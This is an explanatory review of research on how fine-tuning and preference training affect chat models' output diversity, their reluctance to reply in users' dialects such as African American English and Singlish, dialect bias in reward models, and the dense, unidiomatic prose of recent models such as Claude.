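Some fine-tuned models give more varied answers than the people they imitate. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) divide a model's collision probability, the chance that two of its answers match, by that of the human answers. A ratio of 2 means the model has half as many effective choices as people do, and a ratio below 1 means it has more.

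Researchers tested four small chat models against three large opinion surveys. Before further training, three of the models gave too narrow a range of answers, with typical ratios of 1.6 to 2.9, where a ratio above 1 means a model's answers vary less than people's. On programming problems, where the comparison allowed for partial similarity between programs, the ratios ran from 0.74 to 1.64, so at least one model was more varied than human programmers. Further supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on human answers moved the ratios closer to 1, both for models that had varied too little and for those that had varied too much.

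Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the difference between the two collision probabilities can't exceed the square root of the KL divergence from the human distribution to the model's. As the model imitates its examples more closely, its diversity must therefore approach theirs.

This result is good evidence that fine-tuning doesn't always narrow a model, but it doesn't show that preference training avoids narrowing. A model trained by imitation gets closer to its target as it sees more examples, whereas more preference data can only bring RLHF closer to an optimum that may itself be narrow. The result is also consistent with Olmo 3 Think's large loss of variety during SFT. Two models wrote its example answers, so even perfect imitation would have reproduced only those models' variety.

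### Whether readers tire of repetition or of bad prose

An OpenAI employee reportedly suggested that readers dislike chatbot prose because they have seen too much of it, not because it is bad. Mode collapse makes this plausible. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a model wrote three stories from the opening words "Without a goodbye". Each beginning would be acceptable on its own, but all three had a woman called Elara vanishing and her side of the bed cold.

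Karouzos and colleagues' results on fiction support this. An AI judge preferred their post-trained models' stories to the base model's in over 97% of comparisons, even though the post-trained models had lost most of their variety. As with "delve", a rater or AI judge who sees one prompt at a time can't notice that the name Elara recurs from story to story.

Overexposure can't be the whole explanation, because some of the constructions that models overuse take effort to read even the first time. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) reports that leading models use several constructions known to slow readers down more often than paraphrases of the same text do. These include unusual word sequences, verbs made from nouns, and clauses that leave out "that", as in "the plan the team wrote". The overuse was smaller in essays than in conversation and differed between models,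 so how much of the problem comes from repetition and how much from difficult constructions probably varies too.

Researchers could separate the two explanations by asking heavy chatbot users and people who rarely use chatbots to rate the same answers. If overexposure is the main problem, the people who rarely use chatbots should rate a single answer much higher than the heavy users do. Their ratings should then fall if they are shown 20 answers in a row.

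## Why chat models answer in Standard English

A chat model usually replies in Standard English even when the user writes in another variety of English. *Answering in the User's Variety*, an October 2026 study, gives the example of a user asking for advice about a sister "who keep dragging me to the movies". The request is in African American English (AAE), a variety with its own regular grammar that many Black Americans speak. A small OLMo 2 chat model answered it in Standard English, as it did when "keep" was changed to "keeps".

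People tend to adjust their speech to the person they are talking to, which linguists call accommodation. In communication accommodation theory, developed by Howard Giles and others, speakers converge on the other person's way of talking, diverge from it or keep their own for social reasons, and mostly converge towards the variety with more prestige. In a competing theory, convergence is largely automatic, because a construction is easier to produce just after hearing it. A base model should fit this second theory well, since it continues a text in the style of what came before. If so, something in post-training must weaken this tendency.

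### Matching a user's style but not their dialect

Chat models do pick up some of their users' habits. Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, analysed real ChatGPT conversations in eight languages, all with GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. The measure of convergence was

score = P(reply has a feature, given that the message before it has it) − P(reply has the feature)

The score measures how much more often replies contain a type of word when the previous message contained it than they do overall. If half of all replies contain a negative word such as "not", but 71% do when the user has just written one, the score is 0.21. ChatGPT scored about that for negation in English, while its users scored 0.08 when replying to it. For function words in general, such as pronouns and articles, ChatGPT averaged 0.068 and its users 0.035. For common nouns, ChatGPT scored 0.442 and its users 0.141, while people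 talking to other people scored between 0.10 and 0.13. The task may partly explain ChatGPT's noun score, since an answer has to mention what the question was about, but it explains the function word score less well.

Post-training seems to make models match the previous speaker's language less. In *Do language models accommodate their users?* (Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth, 2025), 16 Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models continued conversations between people. The chat versions generally matched the previous speaker less than the base versions did, which often brought them closer to how much people match each other. However, the chat versions repeated proper nouns more.

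A reply can echo a user's pronouns and negatives and still be in Standard English, so these results are weak evidence about dialect. In *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024) tested dialect directly by giving GPT-3.5 about 50 informal messages in each of ten varieties of English and counting ten distinctive features of each variety in the messages and replies. The replies to Standard American messages contained 78% as many of these features as the messages did, and the replies to Standard British messages contained 72% as many. The figure was 10–16% for Indian, Nigerian and Kenyan English, and 2–4% for African American, Irish, Scottish, Singaporean and Jamaican English.

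The British result looks better than it is, because nearly all the features that carried over into the replies are also standard in American English. Distinctively British spelling appeared in 45% of the British messages but only about 5% of the replies.

### Measuring convergence at each training stage

Fleisig and colleagues could test only finished models. *Answering in the User's Variety* followed ten lineages of OLMo, Tülu and Zephyr models, each a series of public checkpoints from one model's training. The researchers wrote 287 everyday requests and used rules to convert each into six varieties: British, Australian, Appalachian and African American English, Nigerian Pidgin, and Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore. Each request also had a Standard American version, called its twin, and informal and formal versions in Standard English.

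A model that repeats the user's own words will seem to have adopted their dialect. The team therefore ignored quotations and any sequence of four words that a reply shared with the request. In what remained, they measured the density of dialect features:

D = dialect forms used ÷ (dialect forms used + places where the standard form appeared instead)

The convergence ratio compares the difference between a model's replies with the difference between the requests:

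CR = [D(replies to dialect) − D(replies to twins)] ÷ [D(dialect requests) − D(twins)]

Suppose the dialect requests use a dialect form in 50% of the places where one could occur, and their twins never do. If replies to the dialect requests use it in 6% of such places and replies to the twins use it in 1%, the ratio is (6 − 1) ÷ 50, or 0.1. A ratio of 1 means the replies differ as much as the requests do, and 0 means they don't differ. Many replies contain few words with a separate British spelling, so for spelling the team counted dialect forms per 100 words instead of using the density. They did the same for Singlish and Nigerian Pidgin.

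The table shows the results for OLMo 2 7B. The team prompted the base model in three ways: with only the user's text, in the chat format the later checkpoints use, and in a transcript of a conversation between a user and an assistant.

| Checkpoint | British spelling | Informal register | AAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, user's text only | 0.136 | – | 0.022 |
| Base, chat format | 0.174 | 0.413 | 0.017 |
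| Base, transcript | 0.171 | 0.023 | 0.001 |
| After SFT | 0.120 | 0.039 | 0.001 |
| After DPO | 0.058 | 0.009 | 0.001 |
| After RLVR | 0.060 | 0.007 | 0.000 |

Convergence on British spelling falls from 0.171 to 0.120 after SFT and to 0.058 after DPO, and it falls whichever base figure is used. For informal register, the direction of the change after SFT depends on the base figure. In the chat format, the score falls from 0.413 to 0.039 after SFT and 0.009 after DPO, but the base model scored only 0.023 in the transcript format, and compared with that figure SFT appears to have raised it slightly. Six lineages had results for all three kinds of prompt. Convergence on British spelling fell after SFT with all three in only three of those lineages, and informal register also did so in only three.

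The evidence about DPO is firmer because the chat format stays the same before and after it. DPO reduced convergence on informal register in all ten lineages and on British spelling in nine. Some accommodation remained, since OLMo 2 7B still scored 0.141 for formal requests after DPO.

In the main experiment, the base model barely mirrored AAE, scoring 0.022 or less, so post-training seemed to have little to remove. The score was low perhaps partly because the requests were generated by rules. The team also tested 225 real AAE tweets, each paired with a human translation into Standard English. On these, the base model scored 0.150 in the chat format and 0.080 with only the user's text, but 0.003 in the transcript. After DPO, the model scored 0.009. Post-training may therefore suppress more AAE in conversations with real users than the main experiment suggests.

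Convergence on informal register also fell between the base and final versions in all 12 further model families, and convergence on British spelling fell in nine. Of five commercial chatbots, including GPT-5.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, none scored above 0.009 for AAE. But all five replied to Nigerian Pidgin partly in Pidgin, with scores from 0.116 for GPT-5.3 to 0.502 for Kimi K2.5. Post-training evidently doesn't have to remove every stigmatised variety, though it is unclear whether the developers intended this exception.

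### Why ordinary training data is enough

Training can lead a model to answer in Standard English even if no one penalises dialect. Detectors for African American English (AAE) or Singlish grammar flagged only 0.81% of the prompts in OLMo 2 7B's preference data, and many of those were false alarms. When a prompt did contain AAE, the preferred and rejected answers used almost the same amount of it. If nearly all the example answers and preferred answers are in Standard English, a model can learn that assistants write that way, whatever dialect the user writes in.

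Human raters' own varieties of English can't be the direct cause for every model family. GPT-4 supplied the preferences for Tülu 2 and Zephyr, according to *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024).

Ryan and colleagues provide earlier evidence about the training stages, although they measured how well models understand users, not how they reply. They gave models transcripts of a game in which one player helps another guess a secret word, and asked the models for the word. The base model Mistral 7B was right about 8% of the time for American, Indian and Nigerian players. One version of SFT raised its accuracy by 29 points for Americans, 20 for Nigerians and 15 for Indians. Across the models, the gap between groups grew from about 1 point to as much as 17, mostly during SFT, and preference training changed little. But when base models are wrong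 over 90% of the time, their accuracy can't differ much between groups, so SFT may have revealed some of the gap rather than created it.

### The ability to write dialect survives

When told to reply in the user's variety of English, the DPO version of OLMo 2 7B used AAE features at 0.567 of their rate in real AAE text, compared with 0.009 by default. Tülu 3 8B reached 0.588 and OLMo 3 7B reached 0.411. All three had lower rates for Singlish, at 0.25 to 0.39. Post-training therefore changes which variety the models use by default much more than it changes their ability to use others. It has a similar effect on the variety of their answers, which verbalized sampling can recover.

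Chat models seem to detect the user's dialect. Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, gave nine chat models the same reasoning problems in AAE and in Standard English. A simple classifier identified which variety a problem was in at least 99% of the time, using only the model's internal state as it gave its answer. This shows that the information is present inside the model, but not that it affects how the model writes.

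### What a DPO update favours

Two models that answer everyone in Standard English may still have learned different preferences. To look for these, the team measured how a training stage changed the probability of two ready-made replies with the same content, one in the user's variety and one in Standard English. For the request about the sister, one reply says "who keep dragging you" and the other "who keeps dragging you". The change for each reply is

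g(x, y) = [ln π_after(y | x) − ln π_before(y | x)] ÷ number of tokens in y

where x is the request, y the reply, and π_before and π_after the model before and after the stage. DPO itself treats a log-ratio of this kind as a reward. The team then calculated a matching bonus, which for AAE is

[g(AAE request, AAE reply) − g(AAE request, standard reply)] − [g(twin, AAE reply) − g(twin, standard reply)]

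The part before the central minus sign measures how far the update favoured the AAE reply for a user who writes AAE. The part after it measures the same for a user who writes Standard English, and subtracting it removes any general shift for or against AAE. If the two parts are −0.03 and −0.01, the bonus is −0.02, so the update moved the model away from AAE more when the user wrote in AAE.

For OLMo 2 7B, the DPO stage had a bonus of −0.018 for AAE and a bonus indistinguishable from zero (0.002) for British spelling. The AAE bonus was negative in nine of the ten lineages. The team then compared British and Australian spelling with AAE and Singlish, adjusting for the reply's length and its likelihood before DPO. DPO favored matching the spelling in all ten lineages, with a pooled difference of 0.020 per token. Over a 100-token reply, that changes the odds by a factor of e², or about 7. The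 effect doesn't show in ordinary replies because a reply in AAE is so unlikely before DPO that it would still be rare after a sevenfold change.

This result is less certain than ten out of ten suggests. The researchers added the adjusted comparison after registering their plans. The analysis they had registered gave a positive result in nine lineages, but a clear one in only two. Without the adjustment, the largest OLMo 2 model showed the opposite pattern. The comparison also sets a spelling difference ("colour" for "color") against a grammatical one ("keep" for "keeps"), and a model may treat the two differently for reasons unrelated to prestige. SFT showed the same contrast in the lineages where the team could measure it, so the preference isn't specific to DPO.

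Several registered predictions failed outright:

- The team expected preference training to widen the gap between how far replies matched prestigious and stigmatised ways of writing. In OLMo 2 7B, the gap shrank from 0.230 to 0.141 after SFT and 0.087 after DPO, and it shrank in every other lineage too.
- They expected chat models to match informal Standard English but not dialect. The models stopped matching either.
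- They expected more formal replies to dialect speakers than to equally informal users of Standard English. After DPO, the replies to dialect speakers were slightly less formal in 19 of 24 comparisons.

These failures support a simple explanation of the replies, that post-training pulls all informal writing towards one standard. Base models already matched prestigious varieties more than stigmatised ones, so at least some of the unequal treatment predates post-training. Yang's results also point to pretraining. In base models, the weight updates computed from an AAE text and its Standard English version were less similar than those from two unrelated Standard English texts.

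### Dialect in reward models

A reward model could push a chat model towards Standard English by scoring dialect lower. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts from RewardBench, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. They used rules to translate the prompts and answers into African American English (AAE). On average, the reward models picked the preferred answer 4 percentage points less often in AAE, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. One reward model favoured a refusal when asked for a partner's iPhone PIN in Standard English, but favoured an answer that gave the PIN when asked "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

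Mire and colleagues also compared scores for the same answer in AAE and in Standard English. All 17 reward models scored the Standard English version higher, even when the prompt was in AAE. The average gap was 0.34 to 0.85 standard deviations with an AAE prompt and 0.39 to 0.96 with a Standard English one, so the user's dialect made little difference to this gap.

However, the results were different for text that people had written. On a set of mostly tweets and their translations, nine reward models scored the AAE version higher, six scored the Standard English version higher, and two showed no clear difference. The rules may have produced awkward AAE, which a reward model could score lower for that reason. The tweets aren't an ideal test either, since they had no prompts and don't resemble chatbot answers. Yang's findings were also mixed. Reward models scored words found only in AAE higher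 than words found only in Standard English, but on whole reasoning problems, the penalty for AAE varied with the task and the model.

Even a clear bias in a reward model may not carry over to the chat model. Ryan and colleagues tested the Starling reward model with questions about countries, and the model rated 99.4% of other countries below the United States on average. The chat model trained with Starling did not seem to acquire that bias.

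### Training a model to match its user

*Answering in the User's Variety* tested whether preference data can restore accommodation by rerunning DPO on OLMo 2 1B with 120,000 of its original pairs, plus new pairs in which the preferred answer was an AAE or Singlish version of the rejected one. To check whether the model had learned more than the features in the new pairs, the paper measured convergence on other features of the same varieties. Adding up to 20,000 pairs made no clear difference. Adding 60,000, a third of the total, raised convergence by an average of 0.043 over four runs.

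Because these pairs always reward dialect, the model also used it with Standard English users, adding between 0.10 and 1.06 dialect features per 100 words to its replies. In one run, its replies to Singlish users contained the trained Singlish features at more than nine times the users' own rate.

The team then designed what they call calibrated accommodation pairs, which combine three kinds of preference:

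- For a dialect user, a reply with about as much dialect as the user's message beats a standard reply.
- For the same user, that reply also beats one with dialect features in every sentence.
- For a Standard English user, a standard reply beats one full of dialect.

The control in this table had the same number of extra pairs, but with both answers in Standard English.

| | Control | One-sided pairs | Calibrated pairs |
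|---|---|---|---|
| Convergence on features not in the pairs | 0.002 | 0.045 | 0.176 |
| Singlish in replies, relative to the user's | 0.00 | 2.59 | 0.79 |
| AAE in replies, relative to the user's | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Dialect features per 100 words, for Standard English users | 0.01 | 0.57 | 0.01 |
| Dialect features per 100 words, after a request for Standard English | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.68 |

Training on the calibrated pairs stopped the model from answering Standard English users in dialect, with no measurable loss in instruction following. But it met only two of the team's five criteria for success. Replies to AAE users still contained far less AAE than the users' messages, and the model kept using some dialect after being asked for Standard English.

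The calibrated pairs' large advantage in convergence is also partly an artefact, because the one-sided pairs came from an older procedure with a formatting fault. One-sided pairs rebuilt with the newer procedure raised convergence by 0.201 over the control, slightly more than the calibrated pairs did. But they also pushed Singlish to over ten times the users' own density, so the main benefit of calibration is that it keeps the model from overusing Singlish. Calibration worked less well on a larger model, Qwen3 8B, where it raised convergence by only 0.017, compared with 0.154 for the one-sided pairs.

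### Whether a model should answer in the user's dialect

Speakers of these varieties disagree about whether they want such replies. Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025), in *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, asked 104 Black Americans which variety a model should use in seven situations. They tended to want mainstream English in formal settings, such as email, and were more open to AAE in casual ones. Many wanted to choose between the two themselves, but for text messages they were more willing to let the model detect their variety and adapt.

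A model that replies in dialect can exaggerate it. Sandoval and colleagues had 228 Black Americans judge passages by GPT-4o mini, Llama 3 and Mixtral, each prompted with instructions to write African American English (AAE) and a few examples. The judges generally found the passages about as authentic as transcripts of Black American speakers. But when they rated the presence of AAE features from −2 to 2, GPT-4o mini's continuations of those transcripts scored 1.18, while the real speech scored 0.18. They also leaned slightly towards calling Llama 3's continuations of tweets mocking.

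Fleisig and colleagues found that native speakers rated GPT-3.5's default replies to the eight less prestigious varieties as 25% more demeaning and 15% more condescending than its replies to the two standard ones. When the researchers told GPT-3.5 to imitate the user's style, ratings for stereotyping rose by 9%. GPT-4 understood the messages better than GPT-3.5 when imitating them, but its replies scored a further 18% higher for stereotyping.

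The speakers' comments were just as divided. A Nigerian was "glad chatgpt is almost thinking and responding like people like me", while an AAE speaker was "somewhat disturbed" by the idea of a chatbot reproducing AAE. A Singaporean found one reply's exaggerated Singlish "slightly cringeworthy". Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAE speakers rated a chatbot that used AAE as less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used Standard English.

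Opinions are so divided that automatically matching a user's dialect would suit some users and offend others. A setting that lets users choose would fit Sandoval and colleagues' findings better, but only if the model follows it. The model trained on calibrated pairs would not be reliable enough for this, since it kept some dialect in its replies even when users asked for Standard English.

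## Why recent models write dense, unidiomatic English

In 2026 many users complained that chat models had begun to write compressed and slightly odd English. The complaints often concerned Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, whose style people nicknamed "Claudish". In the University of Waterloo's *Q and A with the Experts*, the computer scientist Yuntian Deng describes the style as very concise statements about fairly complicated relationships, full of technical expressions such as "gated on" and "load-bearing". Deng's translator between Claudish and plain English drew over a million views on X. According to *Compile by Training* (2026), the translator's instructions for producing plain English are to remove redundant contrasts and structural metaphors while keeping the meaning.

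In *Why is Anthropic's public writing style so unlike Claude's?*, the blogger cmart (2026) quotes "K3 ships zero draft tensors" from an article about the Chinese model Kimi K3. Most people would write "K3 doesn't include any draft tensors". The quoted sentence is short and grammatical, but a reader has to get past an odd verb before reaching the technical term.

A model can leave out small words in every sentence and still write far too many sentences, so dense prose doesn't necessarily make an answer short. Oberoi (2026), in *Anthropic's new Claude Opus 5.5 packs more brains for fewer bucks*, quotes a software engineer whose biggest frustration with leading models had been "Verbose, hard-to-follow output".

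### What makes the sentences hard to read

The most detailed study of the problem so far is *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, which Thomas Hikaru Clark, Matias Martin and Kyle Mahowald published in October 2026. The table shows four of the constructions they counted, with examples from the models they tested and a plainer version of each.

| Construction | A model's wording | Plainer wording |
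|---|---|---|
| Stacked nouns | "Policy 1's class-time shutdown requirement" | The rule in Policy 1 that phones stay off during class |
| Noun used as a verb | "calendar it" | Put it in your calendar |
| Object given a human action | "the time objection misunderstands how service actually functions" | People who object that it takes time misunderstand how service works |
| Dropped "that" | "the job you hate" | The job that you hate |

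Each construction can save words, but earlier reading experiments suggest that it can also make a sentence harder to read. Stacked nouns make the reader decide which noun modifies which, as in the headline "Squad Helps Dog Bite Victim". A noun used as a verb can make the reader go back and work out the sentence again. Readers also use the difference between people and things to predict how a sentence will continue, so a phrase like "the objection misunderstands" may briefly mislead them. When "that" is missing, nothing marks the start of the new clause.

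Clark and colleagues also measured the distance between grammatically related words, such as a verb and its subject, because readers must hold the first word in memory until they reach the second. The last two of their seven measures captured unusual word sequences. One was the rate of adjacent word pairs that never occurred in a large reference collection, and the other was how surprising each word was, given the two before it.

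A simpler measure appears in *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI:

information density = content words ÷ function words

"The plan that the team wrote" has three content words (plan, team, wrote) and three function words, so its density is 1. Dropping "that" raises it to 1.5. The same study uses Flesch Reading Ease, a formula based on words per sentence and syllables per word, in which a higher score is meant to indicate easier text. It is a poor guide to this problem because the stranger sentence "The bug bites here" scores about 118, while "The bug causes problems here" scores about 83.

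### A corpus of chats, coding sessions and essays

Clark and colleagues collected text from 14 models. Nine were large recent ones: four Claude models, three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and two Chinese models with downloadable weights, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5. The others were the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B, and the base, Instruct and Think versions of Olmo 3 7B. The models wrote in three settings:

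- **Chats.** Every model except the two base models held a conversation on each of ten everyday topics, such as learning the guitar at 40. Claude Sonnet 4.6 played the user. Most conversations ran to 12 replies.
- **Coding sessions.** The nine large models each looked for bugs in five public software projects and answered questions from the projects' owner, also played by Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers analysed only the messages that ended each turn, and removed the code.
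- **Essays.** All 14 models wrote ten essays on each of seven school assignments, or 980 in total.

The human comparison texts were film and television subtitles for the chats, Stack Exchange posts for the coding sessions, and 2,934 highly rated essays by American students in grades 6 to 12 for the essays. All nine large models gave human actions to objects and used rare word sequences more often than the human writers did. In conversation, most of them also strung more nouns together, dropped "that" more often and put related words further apart.

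The first of those results depends entirely on the school essays. The researchers did not count human actions in the subtitles or the Stack Exchange posts, and they used both collections to decide which word sequences were rare. Professional writers might also use more metaphors and rarer word combinations than teenagers do. But nobody corrected the students' spelling mistakes, which should have made their word pairs look rarer, and the models still had more rare pairs.

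Film subtitles are an awkward baseline for chats for a different reason. People ask chatbots about subjects that film characters seldom discuss, and this must account for some of the gap between the chats and the subtitles. For example, one of the stacked nouns in Claude Opus 5's replies was "brokerage money market funds", which is the ordinary name for those funds and appeared in advice about where to keep savings.

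### Translating each sentence into Japanese and back

The researchers therefore added a comparison that needs no human baseline. A translation model turned each sentence into Japanese and then back into English. If the result keeps the meaning but loses the odd construction, the chat model could have used plainer wording. "Calendar it", for instance, might come back as "put it on the calendar". They chose Japanese because translating through a language unrelated to English tends to produce more varied paraphrases.

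In all three settings, almost all the large models used rare word sequences more often than the translations of their own sentences did. The same was largely true of nouns used as verbs, human actions attributed to objects, and clauses without "that". Clauses that kept "that" were less common in the models' text than in the translations, so the models were leaving out the optional word more often, not using more clauses of this type in general.

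Stacked nouns and the distance between related words changed less consistently. Both fell after translation in the chats and coding sessions, but in the essays only two models showed a significant change in stacked nouns, and distances stayed the same or grew slightly. Most of the other effects were also smaller in the essays. Clark and colleagues speculate that this is because long exchanges encourage compression, whereas each essay answered a single prompt. Another possibility is that models follow the conventions of the school essay because the form is so familiar.

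The test has an obvious weakness because machine translation makes almost any text plainer. It replaces unusual words with common ones and strips out an author's habits, so a novelist's sentences would probably lose some of their oddities too. But if that were the whole explanation, every model's text should have changed by a similar amount. On rare word sequences, text from the Llama models and the Olmo base model changed little or not at all, while text from the large models changed a lot, so their prose evidently had more for the translation to remove.

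However, the nine large models come from four companies, and models can learn their style from one another's answers, so they are not independent cases. cmart thinks models even mildly distilled from Claude sound like it, and names Kimi K3, a successor to one of the models in this corpus, as an example. A habit that arose at one company could therefore have spread to the others without similar pressures there.

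### Olmo's three versions and two versions of Claude Opus

Within the Olmo family, the difference between original and translated text grew from the base model to Instruct, and again from Instruct to Think, where the effects were as large as in the commercial models. Think is the version trained to reason at length before answering, so this looks like evidence that training for reasoning makes prose harder to read.

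This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the three versions are not successive stages of one training run. The fine-tuning of Olmo 3 Instruct started from the Think model, so if Think was already dense at that point, the later training must have made the prose plainer. Ai2 trained Think on millions of answers written by other reasoning models, and Think may have copied their style. Think also ran under its default prompt, because its template discarded the system prompt the other chat models had, which described a casual conversation. This fault in the set-up could have made Think's chats less conversational.

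The comparison between Claude Opus 5 and its successor, Opus 5.5, is cleaner because both ran under the same protocol. Opus 5.5 scored lower in 19 of 21 comparisons (seven measures in three settings), and in eight of them the 95% confidence intervals did not overlap. The measures are related, so these results represent fewer than 19 separate improvements, but the overall direction is clear.

Users seem to have noticed too. Oberoi reports that Anthropic described communication as a concern among Opus 5 users, and quotes an engineer who found the new model's writing "easy to follow and more coherent than Opus 5's". Anthropic chose these testimonials for a product launch, but they are consistent with measurements it was not involved in, and few other results connect these grammatical counts with readers' opinions.

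### Training a model under a length penalty

Clark and colleagues suggest the cause is a change in what developers reward. Under RLVR, a program checks the answer and no reader has to understand it. If there is also pressure to save tokens, for example because a model can hold only so much text at once, dense wording has an advantage and the reward does not penalize it.

To see whether such pressure can change grammar, they took Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct, a chat model small enough to train on one graphics processor in under an hour and a half. Its task was to turn a structured description of an event into one sentence. Given the event "mail", with "he", "a book" and "the kids" in labelled roles, it could write "He mailed the kids a book" or "He mailed a book to the kids". Both are correct, and the first is one token shorter. The training examples used four pairs of constructions:

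- "gave his wife a gift" or "gave a gift to his wife"
- "the book the professor wrote" or "the book that the professor wrote"
- "knew the answer was wrong" or "knew that the answer was wrong"
- "picked up the book" or "picked the book up", which are equally long and served as a control

The reward for each sentence was

reward = correctness × format − λ × number of tokens

where correctness and format are each 1 or 0, and λ sets the strength of the length penalty. The researchers tried λ at 0, 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, with the KL penalty either off (β = 0) or on (β = 0.04). They ran each of the eight combinations three times from different random seeds. At the weakest length penalty, leaving out "that" gains 0.01, compared with 1 for getting the sentence right.

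The formula for the optimum of RLHF lets us estimate the effect of so small a gain. If two correct sentences differ by Δ tokens, RLHF multiplies the odds of the shorter one over the longer one by e^(λΔ/β). With β at 0.04 and a difference of one token, the formula gives these predictions:

| λ | Odds of the short form multiplied by | Predicted share, starting from 50% | Predicted share, starting from 20% |
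|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.3 | 56% | 24% |
| 0.03 | 2.1 | 68% | 35% |
| 0.1 | 12.2 | 92% | 75% |

With β at zero, only the end of training limits the preference.

The results broadly matched the formula's prediction. With the KL penalty on, the preference for the short form rose gradually as λ increased. With it off, the model omitted "that" more than 98% of the time in both trained constructions, even at the weakest length penalty. People vary more, and are more likely to include "that" when the words after it are hard to predict, which gives the reader a little more time.

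Runs with neither penalty ended up using the short form anywhere from 0% to 100% of the time, depending on the random seed. Rewarding correctness alone was therefore enough to make some runs stop using one of two equally good forms, much as models rewarded equally for 1 and 2 tend to settle on one number. The length penalty determined which form the model settled on.

The absence of a KL penalty isn't an artificial condition, since the reinforcement learning stage of Olmo 3 Think had none either.

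### How far the preference spread

A length penalty would better explain Claudish if the habit of leaving out "that" spread to constructions outside the training examples. It did spread to similar ones. The model also became more likely to leave out "that" in "sure (that) the door was locked" and "so (that) we could follow along", though neither construction was in the training examples.

Of the four less closely related constructions tested, only one changed. Without the KL penalty, the model shifted from "the roof of the old house" towards "the old house's roof". It didn't shift from "in order to" towards "to", or from the passive "it was hit by a falling branch" towards the active "a falling branch hit it", although each of these changes usually saves two tokens instead of one. The fourth test could show little because the model already almost always chose "all the cookies" over "all of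 the cookies".

This evidence suggests that the model learned particular shortcuts more than general brevity. It may have learned to leave out "that" and to use the possessive as separate habits. A larger model with longer training might generalise further, but we can't tell from this experiment.

The experiment also covers only one of the four constructions in the first table, the missing "that", which most readers wouldn't notice. None of the test sentences let the model choose between stacked nouns and a longer phrase, between "calendar it" and "put it in your calendar", or between a bug that "bites" and one that causes problems. Those choices are closer to what people complain about. Clark and colleagues fairly call the experiment a proof of concept.

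### Why RLHF pushes the other way

Human raters tend to prefer longer answers, and reward models exaggerate that preference. In the formula above, a bonus for length is the same as a negative λ. With β at 0.04, a bonus of 0.01 per token would multiply the odds of leaving out "that" by 0.78 instead of 1.3. For this reason, Clark and colleagues think compression is more likely to come from RLVR than from RLHF. RLHF also somewhat discourages obscurity, because raters who can't follow an answer are unlikely to choose it.

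cmart also doubts that raters' choices produced the Claude voice. Authors have competed for readers for centuries, the argument goes, and human writing as a whole never drifted in that direction. This assumes that raters judge text as ordinary readers do, but raters see far less of the repetition.

RLHF favors longer answers, but their sentences aren't necessarily easier to read. Raters compare whole answers, and an answer can get longer by adding points and examples while its sentences stay just as dense. GPT-4o's prose was already full of abstract nouns in 2024, and some reward models choose jargon more than twice as often as people do. So RLHF clearly discourages short answers, but it discourages difficult ones only weakly, if at all, and could even encourage difficulty that sounds expert.

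### How well length pressure fits the commercial models

Nobody outside Anthropic or OpenAI can check whether a length penalty made their models' prose dense, and the available evidence only partly fits that explanation.

Claude Opus 5 writes more densely than Opus 5.5 but was less economical with tokens, the opposite of what one would expect if pressure to save tokens caused the density. Clark and colleagues ended a coding session early if the messages they were analysing reached about 8,000 tokens in total, which happened in three of the 45 sessions, all with Opus 5. The five coding sessions cost $53.53 with Opus 5 and $12.35 with Opus 5.5. At Anthropic's listed prices, as reported by Oberoi, Opus 5 cost 25% more per token than Opus 5.5 for most text, and two and a half times as much for text reread from a cache. Opus 5 therefore probably processed between 1.7 and 3.5 times as much text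 as Opus 5.5, depending on how much came from the cache.

Anthropic's own figures for ordinary use show a similar trend. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the new model costs 40% less to run than Opus 5 on typical workloads. *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026) reports that the smaller model writes more clearly than the previous generation and typically needs far fewer tokens for the same work. A model can evidently become cheaper to run and write more plainly at the same time, perhaps because most of the savings come from taking fewer steps. An agent that reads thousands of lines of code saves very little by leaving out words like "that" when it writes.

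Olmo 3 raises a similar difficulty. Ai2 adjusted the answer lengths in Olmo 3 Instruct's preference data to encourage brevity, but Instruct's prose was less dense than Think's. This suggests that encouraging brevity needn't produce Claudish, though it isn't decisive, because preferring shorter answers is a different kind of pressure from penalizing every token.

### Whether the sentences are really harder to understand

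Clark and colleagues counted features that slow readers down in other experiments, but they didn't have anyone read the models' text and answer questions about it. Some of the examples they counted look harmless. They include "mirrors" in "This process mirrors real-world challenges" as a noun used as a verb, though it is ordinary English and takes no more effort to read than "resembles". The total is a rough guide to difficulty because it combines such examples with harder cases like "calendar it". The researchers also note that clauses such as "the job you hate" cause less trouble when they are common or when they describe a thing instead of a person.

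Some of the difficulty may also wear off. Deng says that people who get used to Claudish can understand an agent's reports immediately, and admits to now calling things "byte-identical". Physics arXiv Blog (2026), in *AI writing has become harder to read. This is why*, points out that practice can remove unfamiliarity but can't enlarge a reader's working memory. If so, experienced users should stop stumbling over "gated on" but still have trouble with long stacks of nouns. Measuring people's reading times and comprehension on the original sentences and their translated versions would test this directly.

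### Whether private reasoning leaks into answers

The AI researcher Peter Henderson has suggested another explanation, that a model's answers pick up the style of its private reasoning. A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers. Under RLVR, this working only has to lead to a correct answer, so it can drift into shorthand that suits the model. The same network writes the answer, and may use the same shorthand there.

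The two explanations are compatible. Developers have more reason to limit the length of reasoning than of answers, because reasoning often uses more tokens. A length penalty could therefore compress the reasoning first and affect the answers only if the compressed style leaks into them. That would explain how Opus 5 could write long reports in dense sentences, since nothing would have limited the reports' length.

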